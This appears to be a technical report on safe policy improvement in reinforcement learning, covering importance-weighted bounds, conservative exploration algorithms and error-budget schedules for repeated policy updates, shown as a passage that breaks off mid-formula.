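# Safety guarantees for sequences of policy updates when later training data depend on earlier policies

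## Policies, the data they generate, and the guarantee for one update

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In many applications, learning continues after a policy is deployed. The operator collects data while the policy runs, trains a candidate replacement on those data, tests the candidate, and then either deploys it or keeps the old policy. The loop then repeats with data from whichever policy was chosen. The theory of safe policy improvement concerns what an operator can guarantee about this loop, and its basic result, from 2015, covers a single pass.

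For example, an online shop might show each visitor one of two offers, a discount or free delivery. The state is what the shop knows about the visitor at that moment (new or returning, on a phone or a laptop), and the action is the offer. The reward is 1 if the visitor buys something and 0 otherwise. Visitors may come back, and the full record of one visitor's states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return the shop would earn over an endless stream of visitors if π chose the offers. The shop can only estimate J(π) because it has a finite number of visitors.

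The behaviour policy is the one that was running when a given piece of data was collected. The incumbent is the policy deployed now, the candidate is the new policy that might replace it, and the baseline policy is the fixed policy in use before any learning began. The baseline, incumbent and behaviour policy are the same in the first round but may differ in later rounds.

### Judging one policy from another policy's data

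The shop wants to know how good a candidate is before any visitor meets it. A plain average of past returns will not do, because the incumbent showed the two offers in different proportions. Importance weighting corrects for the difference. For a trajectory τ with states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T, the importance weight of a candidate π_c relative to the behaviour policy π_b is

w(τ) = [π_c(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_c(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

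and the weighted return is w(τ) · R(τ), where R(τ) is the ordinary return. If P_b(τ) and P_c(τ) are the probabilities of the trajectory under the two policies, the average weighted return in the behaviour policy's data is

Σ P_b(τ) · [P_c(τ) / P_b(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ P_c(τ) · R(τ) = J(π_c).

Replacing P_c(τ) / P_b(τ) with w(τ) makes this usable. A trajectory's probability is a product of environment terms (how likely such a visitor is, how likely a purchase is after this offer) and policy terms. The environment terms are the same under both policies, so they cancel, leaving only action probabilities, which the operator can look up. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also builds on the fact that each candidate policy's action probabilities are known exactly, even though the world's response to an action is not.

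Here is the shop's arithmetic for 1,000 visitors who each came once.

| Offer | Incumbent's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Visitors | Buyers | Buyers × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 800 | 40 | 15 |
| Free delivery | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 200 | 20 | 70 |

The incumbent earned 60 purchases per 1,000 visitors, a return of 0.060. The weighted total for the candidate is 85, so its estimated return is 0.085. A direct calculation gives the same result. Since 5% of visitors buy after seeing the discount and 10% after seeing free delivery, the candidate's return is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.085. Over several visits the weights multiply, so a visitor who saw free delivery three times in a row has a weight of about 43. Estimates become less precise as the difference between the policies grows.

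The method needs coverage, which means the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. If the incumbent had never offered free delivery, the data would contain no information about it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral dissertation, proves that when returns are never negative, missing coverage can only pull the average weighted return below J(π_c). This error is safe for a lower bound because it may make a good candidate fail but does not help a bad one pass.

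The cancellation also requires the environment to stay the same between data collection and deployment. Thomas gives two examples where it changes, a robot whose joints have worn since engineers recorded its data and a bacterium that has become resistant to a treatment that worked in the historical records. In such cases, the guarantees below hold only approximately.

### What the guarantee promises

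Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose two numbers, a floor J_min for the expected return and an error budget δ. Their algorithm takes in the recorded trajectories, each labelled with the policy that produced it, and returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found". The guarantee is

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with J(π) < J_min) ≤ δ.

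The probability is over the data. If δ = 0.05 and the shop reran the whole procedure many times with new visitors, at most one rerun in twenty would end with a policy below the floor.

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, counted over all runs, including those that return nothing. Thomas shows that this does not give 95% confidence that a returned policy clears the floor, because the share of bad policies among those returned can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 1,000 shops run the algorithm with a floor so high that no policy can reach it. The guarantee allows 50 of them to receive a policy, and all 50 policies would be bad. For this reason, Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" in the dissertation and used "safe policy improvement" instead.

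An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the guarantee but never improves the policy, so a useful way to compare methods is by how often they find a real improvement while staying within the δ bound.

A policy can also clear the floor and still be worse than the baseline policy. The floor is a fixed number, which Thomas and colleagues set in their experiments to an estimate of the initial policy's return. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) object in *CSPI-MT* that the guarantee does not account for the error in this estimate. In the shop, a floor of 0.060 estimated from 8,000 visitors has a standard error of nearly 0.003. If the incumbent's true return is 0.063, a candidate with a true return of 0.061 clears the floor but is worse than the incumbent. Cho and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the lower bound on the difference between the two policies' returns, which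 seems the better choice whenever the operator's aim is to do no worse than the current policy.

### The batch algorithm

The guarantee breaks if the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound for every candidate policy on all the data and returns one whose bound clears the floor. With only two candidates, both bad, each has a chance of up to δ of passing by luck, so the chance of returning a bad policy can be as large as 2δ. A real search considers far more than two candidates. Prinster and colleagues describe the same bias for estimates of risk: an agent that picks the most aggressive candidate that still looks safe tends to pick one whose estimated risk is too low.

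Thomas and colleagues get round this by splitting the data.

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the search set, and nothing else, to choose a single candidate.
3. On the test set, compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at least J_min, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

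The guarantee holds because the candidate is fixed before the test set is used. If the candidate's true return is below J_min, it can pass only if the lower bound exceeds that true return, which happens with probability at most δ for a valid bound at confidence 1 − δ. This argument does not depend on how step 2 works. A poor search wastes data and produces candidates that fail, but it cannot raise the error rate above δ.

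Step 2 still determines whether the method is useful. A policy with a high predicted return doesn't help if the test set is too small to confirm that return. The search therefore predicts the lower bound that the test would give each policy, based on the number of trajectories in the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted return. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

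With little data, this search overfits, finding policies that do well on the search set and then fail. Thomas and colleagues therefore restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. They choose the mixing weight by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the search set and scoring on the rest. At a weight of one half, an action with probability 0.4 under the initial policy must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 under the mixture. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the restriction cut the data needed for a first improvement from 900 trajectories to 400 under the strictest of their bounds.

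Cho and colleagues point out, however, that when outcomes are noisy and gains are small, an operator who tests only one candidate often sees it fail and learns nothing. They study policies that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff, and they test several cutoffs at once, with bounds wide enough to hold for all of them together.

The split-and-test pattern has since been applied to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses it with an upper bound on unsafe behaviour instead of a lower bound on return, and can still return no solution. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a related rule to systems that generate N answers and keep the best. The operator moves from one answer to several only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive. This second guarantee is asymptotic,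 so it holds in the limit of large samples and only approximately for any finite sample.

### Three lower bounds

The guarantee now depends on step 3, which is difficult to carry out with weighted returns. In a small simulated maze, Thomas evaluated a candidate with a true return of 0.900 using 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random. The average weighted return was also 0.900 to three decimals, but only because a few huge values made up for many tiny ones. About 70% of the individual values were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261.

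The textbook tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and b it gives the lower bound

average − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The bound is loose because b, the largest possible value, can be enormous. In the maze it was about 9 × 10⁵⁹. *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning (Brunskill, 2018) shows the effect on mountain car. With 100,000 trajectories and a true return of 0.19, the 95% lower bound was correct but useless, because it was millions below zero.

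Thomas and colleagues offer three alternatives. Their own concentration inequality (the general name for a bound on how far an average strays from its true value) first cuts every weighted return down to a ceiling c. Cutting off large values can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the trimmed average is also a lower bound on J(π_c). The penalty then depends on c and on the sample variance s² of the trimmed values, and no longer on b:

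trimmed average − 7c · ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1) − √(2s² · ln(2/δ) / n).

The algorithm chooses c using one twentieth of the values and computes the bound from the rest. This bound is exact, meaning that if the environment is stationary, the error rate is at most δ at every sample size.

Student's t-test subtracts a multiple of s/√n from the untrimmed average, assuming that the average follows a normal distribution. That assumption becomes true as n grows but is false for any finite sample of this kind. The third option, a version of the bootstrap called BCa, draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, measures how much their averages vary, and corrects for bias and skew. It assumes that the sample fairly represents the distribution it came from. Both methods are approximate, and Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses them "semi-safe".

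The choice of method can change the shop's decision. Suppose the shop has 10,000 visitors, sets 8,000 aside for the test, and sees exactly the purchase rates given earlier. The floor is 0.060 and the candidate's estimate is 0.085. Hoeffding's inequality, with b = 3.5, gives a lower bound of 0.037, which is below the floor, so the shop keeps its incumbent. With any of the other three methods, it would approve the candidate. The last column of the table below comes from a simulation in which Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds for a skewed distribution 100,000 times, with samples of 20 to 2,000.

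| Bound | Status | Lower bound in the shop | Errors in simulation (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed concentration inequality | exact | 0.066 | none |
| t-test | approximate | 0.076 | below 5%, rising towards it with more data |
| BCa bootstrap | approximate | 0.076 | about 5% throughout |

The exact bound made no errors where 5% would be allowed, so it uses data inefficiently. On mountain car it never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, whereas the bootstrap could already find improvements. With 5,000, all three methods reached an optimal policy. The t-test is cautious here because a typical sample misses the rare large values, which makes its average low. This tends to happen with such distributions but isn't guaranteed. In a longer run of the simulation for the dissertation, with samples as small as five, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

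Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate bounds by arguing that assuming a normally distributed average may be less wrong than assuming an unchanging environment, which every method here does. This argument is reasonable with thousands of trajectories. It is weaker for small samples, or where one bad deployment would be very harmful, because the errors from the two assumptions can add up.

More recent work mostly accepts approximate bounds and looks for better candidate policies. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds candidates that use the baseline policy wherever several near-optimal policies disagree. The paper compares this method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one using a finite-sample bound and one a t-test, on synthetic data with δ = 0.05. The new method kept its error rate within 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions, and with 1,000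 or more observations it found improvements more often than either version. With 500 or fewer, a simpler rule that tested only the policy with the best estimated return did better.

### Running it again

Suppose the shop's candidate passes and is deployed. The shop now offers free delivery to 70% of visitors, the new data contain much more information about it than the old data did, and the operator wants to update the policy again. Thomas and colleagues describe Daedalus, a repeated version of their algorithm, for this purpose.

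But the proof for one update assumes that the behaviour policy was fixed before any data arrived. In the second round, the behaviour policy depends on data from the first. If a few dozen more visitors had left without buying, the candidate might have failed its test, and the old policy would still be collecting the data. The operator would also like to reuse the 8,000 trajectories from the first test, although they helped determine which policy was used next. Each run also has its own δ, and the proof for one update leaves open what the shop can promise after forty updates, either about the fortieth policy or about all forty together.

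## What a guarantee can promise about a whole sequence

An operator who plans forty updates must first decide what the guarantee should cover, because "safe" can mean at least five different things for a sequence, and a method that satisfies one can violate another. Here π₀ is the baseline policy, π₁, π₂, … are the policies in use after each update, and W_k is the event that the k-th safety test wrongly approves a candidate.

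- (a) Each update is probably right: Pr(W_k) ≤ δ for every k.
- (b) All updates are probably right: Pr(W_k occurs for at least one k) ≤ δ.
- (c) No policy is worse than the baseline: J(π_k) ≥ J(π₀) for every k.
- (d) No policy is worse than its predecessor: J(π_k) ≥ J(π_{k−1}) for every k.
- (e) The running total keeps up with the baseline's: J(π₁) + … + J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · J(π₀) for every k.

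In (e), α is the share of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to lose, and every policy runs for the same length of time.

With δ = 0.05, promise (a) allows an average of two wrong approvals in forty updates. Promise (b) allows only one sequence of forty updates in twenty to contain any wrong approval, so each test has to be stricter. Promises (c), (d) and (e) concern true returns, which the operator can only estimate, so a method can usually guarantee each of them only with probability 1 − δ. A sequence without wrong approvals satisfies (c) if every test compares the candidate with the baseline, and (d) if every test compares it with the incumbent.

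Suppose the baseline's expected return is 0.60 and four updates follow.

| Update | Expected return | Change from predecessor | Difference from baseline | Running total | Baseline's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | +0.06 | +0.06 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.03 | +0.03 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | +0.07 | +0.10 | 1.99 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.58 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 2.57 | 2.40 |

Promise (d) fails at the second update, although the new policy still beats the baseline, and again at the fourth. Promise (c) fails only at the fourth. The running total stays ahead of the baseline's throughout, so (e) holds even with α = 0. The fourth approval was a mistake whether the tests compared candidates with the baseline or with the incumbent, but the second was a mistake only if they compared them with the incumbent.

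A sequence that satisfies (d) satisfies (c), and one that satisfies (c) satisfies (e), but neither implication holds in reverse. With α = 0.1, the operator in the example could deploy a fifth policy with a return of only 0.13 and still satisfy (e), because 2.57 + 0.13 = 2.70, which is exactly 90% of the baseline's total of 3.00. A company that cares about its yearly revenue might accept this, but a clinic probably would not, because its fifth group of patients gains nothing from good results in the first four.

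### Earlier reward as a budget

Methods that keep promise (e) while they learn go by the name of conservative exploration. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced the problem with a fictional company that wants to find better content for its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. They model it as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. One action is the default, with a known mean reward μ₀. After t rounds the budget is

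Z_t = (sum of the mean rewards of the actions taken) − (1 − α) · t · μ₀,

and promise (e) holds as long as Z_t never becomes negative.

With μ₀ = 0.60 and α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.54 per round, so each round of the default adds αμ₀ = 0.06 to the budget. Nine such rounds add 0.54, enough to cover one round of an untested action that might earn nothing. If the data later show that this action earns at least 0.50, another trial uses only 0.04 of the budget. Once the lower bound on the action's reward passes 0.54, trials add to the budget.

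The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, works like this in each round:

1. Compute a confidence interval for the mean reward of every action.
2. Pick the action whose interval has the highest upper end, as the one that might be best.
3. Compute a lower bound on the budget after taking this action, using the lower ends of the intervals for all actions taken so far.
4. Take the action if this bound is not negative. Otherwise take the default.

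With probability 1 − δ, the intervals hold for all actions and all rounds at once, so the guarantee covers the whole run even though each choice depends on earlier data.

The reward lost this way is usually measured by regret, the total amount by which the learner's expected reward falls short of what the best action would have earned. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T eventually does about as well as the best action. Wu and colleagues show that an obvious alternative to Conservative UCB, playing the default for a long time and then exploring freely, multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 17 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds a term of order A/(αμ₀) for A actions, and their lower bound shows that an added term is unavoidable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten actions this term is larger than the ordinary regret √(AT) only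 during the first 2,800 rounds or so, so most of the extra regret comes early.

In practice these algorithms are more cautious than they need to be. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a version that could check the true budget, and its regret was almost the same as without any constraint. The excess caution therefore came from loose lower bounds on the budget. The paper's own algorithm adds up the rewards it has actually received and subtracts a single allowance for chance, whereas the older test uses a pessimistic estimate for each past action. It also looks for the most promising action among those that pass the budget test, so it need not return to the default whenever its first choice fails. It did better in experiments, but its regret bound is of the same order as before. The paper also considers a setting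 where the operator checks the total only at set times, such as every few days. As the checks become less frequent, the regret bound gets closer to that of unconstrained exploration.

### From single actions to policies

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit, an exploratory policy can change the states that later policies face. For example, if a shop tries heavy discounts, its visitors may become unwilling to pay full price, and the baseline policy will then earn less than it used to. Returning to the baseline may therefore fail to rebuild the budget.

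*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) considers four ways to state promise (e) in this setting. The first uses each policy's long-run average reward, which may be far from what the policy earns in a short run from an unfavourable state. The second compares the rewards actually received with those the baseline would have received. No algorithm can guarantee this, because even the optimal policy can be unlucky when the baseline would have been lucky. An allowance for luck would have to grow like √t, which weakens the promise over time. The third averages over all the ways the learning process could have gone, but the operator sees only one of them and cannot estimate that average well. The paper therefore adopts the fourth, which takes the policies the learner actually ran as given and compares their expected total reward with the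 baseline's. When the task consists of separate episodes of fixed length, this is the formula in (e).

A guarantee can cover the rewards actually received when the baseline's reward does not vary. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) imposes a constraint on received rewards for a default action whose reward is known and constant. The nine-for-one calculation above then holds with certainty if rewards are never negative.

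Even with luck removed from the comparison, "never below the baseline" cannot be guaranteed with certainty if regret must also grow more slowly than T. *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* (2025) studies a learner that repeatedly decides when to stop and take the current offer, then sees every outcome it could have had, so it has no need to explore. The paper proves that even this learner cannot have both regret that grows more slowly than T and, with probability one, an expected reward at least equal to the baseline's in every round. Past data can always be misleading, so a learner that must never be wrong cannot act on them. The guarantee therefore has to allow a small probability of failure. When the learner does have to explore, setting α = 0 creates another difficulty, because playing the baseline then adds nothing to the budget.

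CUCRL2, the algorithm that Garcelon and colleagues propose for tasks without restarts, keeps a set of all models of the environment consistent with the data. It finds the best policy under the most favourable model. It then evaluates this policy and all earlier ones under unfavourable models, and runs the new policy only if the total is high enough. With high probability the algorithm satisfies promise (e) at every step, and its regret is of order √T, the same as without the constraint. It may run the baseline for up to about √T steps, whereas in bandits this number stays bounded. With episodes of fixed length, the number of baseline episodes grows only like log T.

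The proof for tasks without restarts assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other in finite expected time, whatever policy it follows. This assumption rules out irreversible damage, which is often the reason for wanting a guarantee. In a simulated stock-ordering task, the baseline earned a reward of 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 never violated the constraint in 100 runs, while the unconstrained algorithm often did, most of all when α was small. The experiments re-estimated the values of past policies as data arrived, which improves the estimates, but the regret proof does not cover this.

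### A floor under every episode

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* that a running total is the wrong measure for a robot learning to walk, because good early episodes do not repair the damage from a bad one. They require that, with probability 1 − δ, every policy satisfies J(π_k) ≥ J(π₀) − κ, where κ is a fixed tolerated loss. This relaxes promise (c). With κ = 0.06, the minimum return is 0.54, so all four policies in the example pass, but a policy with a return of 0.13 would not.

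This constraint is harder to satisfy because the learner cannot use good results in earlier episodes to offset risk in a later one. At the start, almost any new policy has a lower bound below the floor, so the learner can only take small risks within each episode. Suppose the baseline's lower bound is 0.60 and that of a promising new policy is 0.30. If the learner uses the new policy with probability 0.2 and the baseline otherwise, the combined bound is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.54, which just meets the floor.

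EpsMix, one of the two algorithms in the paper, makes this random choice once at the start of each episode. The average over the choice meets the floor, but an episode in which the new policy is chosen may not. StepMix, which is stricter, considers policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps of an episode and the new policy afterwards. It finds the earliest switch whose lower bound meets the floor, then mixes in the policy that switches one step earlier, just enough to bring the bound down to the floor. As data accumulate, the switch moves towards the start of the episode until the new policy runs for the whole episode.

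Neither algorithm broke the constraint in tests on small random environments, but an unconstrained algorithm broke it in early episodes. Li and colleagues also show that the operator can learn the baseline from recorded data if there are enough trajectories. The number needed grows like 1/κ² as the tolerated loss shrinks.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies a similar constraint to individual actions. Each action's expected reward must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's in the same round.

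### Larger policy classes and fewer changes

CUCRL2 and StepMix estimate how every action in every state leads to the next state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint positions. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) shows how to check promise (e) without such a model. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, estimates any policy's return from all trajectories collected so far. Its importance weights divide by the trajectory's average probability under all the policies already run, and it caps very large weights. COPTIMIST adds up lower bounds on the returns of all past policies and the new one, and runs the new one only if the sum is at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total return.

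A guarantee for the whole sequence requires coverage across the whole policy class. Nobody knows in advance which policies the learner will try, so Daoudi and colleagues assume that the weights do not grow too large for any sequence of policies in the class. The assumption fails if the class contains two policies that never take the same action. The operator can make it hold by restricting the class, but a narrower class may leave out the best policy.

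Each policy change takes engineering work, so an operator also has reason to limit the number of changes. The earlier bandit algorithms may change their choice in almost every round. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) presents SafePE, an algorithm that reduces the number of changes to the order of A log T for A actions and T rounds. SafePE works in phases, each aiming to halve the uncertainty about the remaining actions. At the start of a phase, it fixes how often to take each action so that the total reward is high enough even under the worst rewards consistent with the previous phase's data. It plays the default first to build the budget before the riskier trials. At the end of the phase, it drops actions that are clearly worse than the best one. With ten actions and a million rounds, there are at most 20 phases and 220 changes.

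SafePE also makes better use of the permitted loss in reward than the common practice of following the production policy most of the time and choosing at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton give an example with three actions that the production policy takes with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new policy must keep at least 80% of the old reward, whatever reward each action brings. The best mixture with uniform random choice takes the rarest action with probability 0.205. SafePE gives the spare probability to the rarest actions first, which produces probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. These satisfy the same constraint and yield more data on the rarest action.

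The table compares the regret bounds without constants, logarithms or smaller terms. T is the number of rounds or episodes (steps for CUCRL2), A the number of actions, S the number of states, H the number of steps per episode, J₀ the baseline's return and Δ the amount by which the best policy's return exceeds it.

| Method | What must keep up with the baseline | Regret without the constraint | Added by the constraint |
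|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB (Wu and colleagues) | running total | √(AT) | A/(αJ₀) |
| SafePE (Zhu and Kveton) | running total | √(AT) | A/(αJ₀) |
| CUCRL2 (Garcelon and colleagues) | running total, no restarts | √T | up to order √T |
| StepMix (Li and colleagues) | every episode, with slack κ | √(H³SAT) | H³SAΔ/κ² |
| COPTIMIST (Daoudi and colleagues) | running total | between √T and T, depending on the weights | a power of log T |

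For StepMix, the known lower bound for the easier running-total constraint has κ(κ + Δ) where the table has κ². The two differ by a factor of 1 + Δ/κ, which Li and colleagues describe as a small constant. The factor doesn't depend on T, but it grows as the operator becomes stricter and κ gets smaller. If the best policy earns 0.70 and the baseline earns 0.60, the factor is under 3 for κ = 0.06 and 11 for κ = 0.01.

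### Preferences in place of rewards

Many systems observe only which of two options a user preferred, not a numerical reward. Developers also use this kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that the earlier budget test can fail completely with such feedback. Comparisons reveal only differences in quality, so the absolute level may stay uncertain however much data arrive. A lower bound on the total can then stay loose forever, and regret can grow in proportion to T.

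They therefore score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences in utility. Comparing the baseline with itself would give no information, so when the algorithm falls back on the baseline, it pairs it with an option whose utility is still highly uncertain. For linear utilities, regret is of order √T plus a term that does not grow with T. In simulations, the method met the constraint in every round, while unconstrained versions violated it early on in nearly all settings. However, the constraint counts only the better of the two options, so a user may still see a poor one next to the baseline.

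### A loss that does not grow with time

Promise (e) permits a larger total loss the longer the system runs. With α = 0.1 and a baseline return of 0.60 per round, the learner's total return may be 60 below the baseline's after 1,000 rounds and 60,000 below after a million. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) criticises conservative bandits for this, and aims to keep the total loss relative to the baseline nearly constant.

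Such a limit is much harder to meet when the learner sees only the rewards of its own actions. If the baseline always takes the same action, trying any alternative risks a loss, and the learner soon uses up a fixed allowance for losses. It may then miss an alternative that becomes much better later, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) avoids this by assuming that the baseline takes every action with some positive probability. Running the baseline then provides data about all actions with no loss relative to the baseline. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) extends the result to rewards that arrive late.

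Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, weaken the assumption for actions made up of parts, such as routes through a road network. Every road must lie on some route that the baseline uses, but the baseline need not ever use the best route. Their algorithm, DUET, follows the learner with some probability and the baseline otherwise. It doubles that probability when the learner's estimated advantage over the baseline is large enough to offset the larger risk that follows. If the learner's own estimated regret exceeds its allowance, DUET doubles the allowance and restarts with a smaller probability of following the learner.

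The expected loss relative to the baseline grows only as log T over T rounds. If each action is a single part, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the baseline takes every action at least 10% of the time, the bound after a million rounds is 56. Regret relative to the best fixed action is of order √T up to logarithms, even if the losses change arbitrarily over time. Hu and colleagues show that without coverage, holding the loss relative to the baseline to log T can force regret of order T/log T, which is almost as bad as not learning at all. Their log T bound also applies only to the average loss at a time fixed in advance, so a single run can lose more. Conservative UCB's guarantee is weaker but holds at every round with probability 1 − δ.

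## How error probabilities add up over many updates

Suppose an operator tests twenty candidates, none of them better than the incumbent, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving its candidate. If the tests are independent, all twenty candidates are rejected with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is 64%. With forty candidates, it is 87%. The 5% limit on error therefore holds for each test but not for the sequence as a whole.

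In practice the tests depend on each other, because the result of one decides which policy collects the data for the next. If each of twenty tests has a 5% chance of a wrong approval, the chance of at least one can be anything from 5%, if the errors always occur together, to 100%, if they never coincide. The union bound, which holds in all these cases, is that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, since the sum counts an outcome twice if two of the events occur in it. For k tests at level δ, the chance of any wrong approval is therefore at most kδ.

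If each test has a 5% chance of error, the union bound reaches 100% after twenty tests and guarantees nothing. If the operator runs each test at 0.25% instead, the bound for all twenty is 5%. Independent tests at that level would have a 4.9% chance of at least one error, so allowing for any kind of dependence raises the bound by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Statisticians call the probability in promise (b) the family-wise error rate. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, study how to control it when hypotheses arrive one at a time and their total number is unknown. One of their examples is a project to switch off 20,000 mouse genes and record the effects of each change. Policy updates are more complicated, since the genes exist regardless of earlier test results, while the third candidate policy may exist only because the second one passed.

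### A theorem for candidates that depend on earlier tests

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that allows for this. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test. This report uses the September 2026 version of the theorem.

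Let H_k be the event that the k-th candidate policy is no better than the incumbent, and A_k the event that the operator approves it. A wrong approval, W_k, occurs when both happen, so approving a candidate that performs exactly as well as the incumbent counts as an error. The history before test k contains all earlier data and decisions, the two policies to be compared, the scoring rule and the test's level α_k.

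- Conditional validity: for every possible history in which H_k is true, the probability of approval given that history is at most α_k.
- A fixed budget: the operator sets α_k before seeing any data from test k, and α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ however the sequence unfolds.

Under these conditions, the probability of any wrong approval, in a sequence of any length, is at most δ. The proof takes four steps.

1. Fix the history before test k. It determines which two policies the test compares, so H_k is now either true or false, although the operator doesn't know which.
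2. If H_k is false, a wrong approval is impossible. If H_k is true, conditional validity limits its probability to α_k. Either way, Pr(W_k | history) ≤ α_k.
3. Average over all histories. This gives Pr(W_k) ≤ E[α_k], where E denotes the average.
4. Apply the union bound. The probability of at least one wrong approval is at most E[α₁] + E[α₂] + …, which equals E[α₁ + α₂ + …] and is therefore at most δ.

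The proof uses conditional validity only at step 2, but it fails without it. Testing on fresh data ensures conditional validity, as the separate test set did for a single update, because new visitors' purchases don't depend on how the shop chose its candidate. The condition fails if the shop tests the candidate on data used to choose it.

The proof does not assume that errors in different updates are independent. Suppose the shop's second candidate is bad if the first one passed by luck, and good otherwise. The probability of a second wrong approval is then up to α₂ if the first candidate passed by luck, and zero otherwise. The proof still holds because this probability never exceeds α₂. The error levels can also depend on earlier results. For example, an operator can save part of the error budget for a promising candidate, as long as they decide this before that candidate's test data come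 in.

Feng, Emerson and Simon had already used a union bound for repeated approvals of medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), and Wu and colleagues do not present any of their statistics as new.

### When the deployed policy never gets worse

The theorem implies promise (d) if two more premises hold. The first is that the objective stays the same throughout. The second is that the deployed policy changes only when a candidate passes the test, and that the operator then installs exactly the candidate that was tested. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every approved update raises the expected return, so the deployed policy never gets worse.

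If the shop switches its objective from sales to profit after the tenth update, all twenty updates can improve the objective in use at the time while sales end up lower than they began. The second premise is easy to violate in machine learning, where "the candidate" can mean either a trained model with fixed parameters or a training procedure, which produces a different model each time it runs with new random numbers. Testing one trained model on new examples does not justify adopting the procedure for future runs, because that would require scores from many separate runs.

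The system must also be unable to alter the test. Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget are in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. A change to that layer needs its own justification.

As with the guarantee for one update, a gate that rejects everything satisfies the theorem.

### Dividing the error budget

If the operator knows that there will be K tests, the simplest schedule gives each one δ/K. If the number is unknown, the levels have to shrink fast enough for an endless sequence to have a finite sum. One choice is

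α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first k levels add up to δ · k/(k + 1). With δ = 0.05, the level is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and about 0.012% for the twentieth.

Tian and Ramdas analyse how quickly the levels should fall. For levels proportional to 1/k^q, the number of true effects found in an endless sequence is highest when q is just above 1, because this leaves more of the budget for later tests. If the sequence stops after N tests, a q this small wastes the part of the budget reserved for tests that never happen. The best q therefore falls towards 1 as N grows.

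Only tests that could lead to an approval use up the error budget, so the operator may screen hundreds of ideas on old data before opening a formal test for one of them. Every opened test counts, even if it fails or crashes, and restarting the software must not reset the counter.

### What the stricter levels cost in data

A stricter level requires more data to approve the same improvement. Suppose each paired observation scores the candidate and the incumbent on the same randomly drawn case. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference X lies between −1 and 1, and its mean is the true gain μ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the operator can approve the candidate when

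average of X − √(2 ln(1/α_k) / n) > 0,

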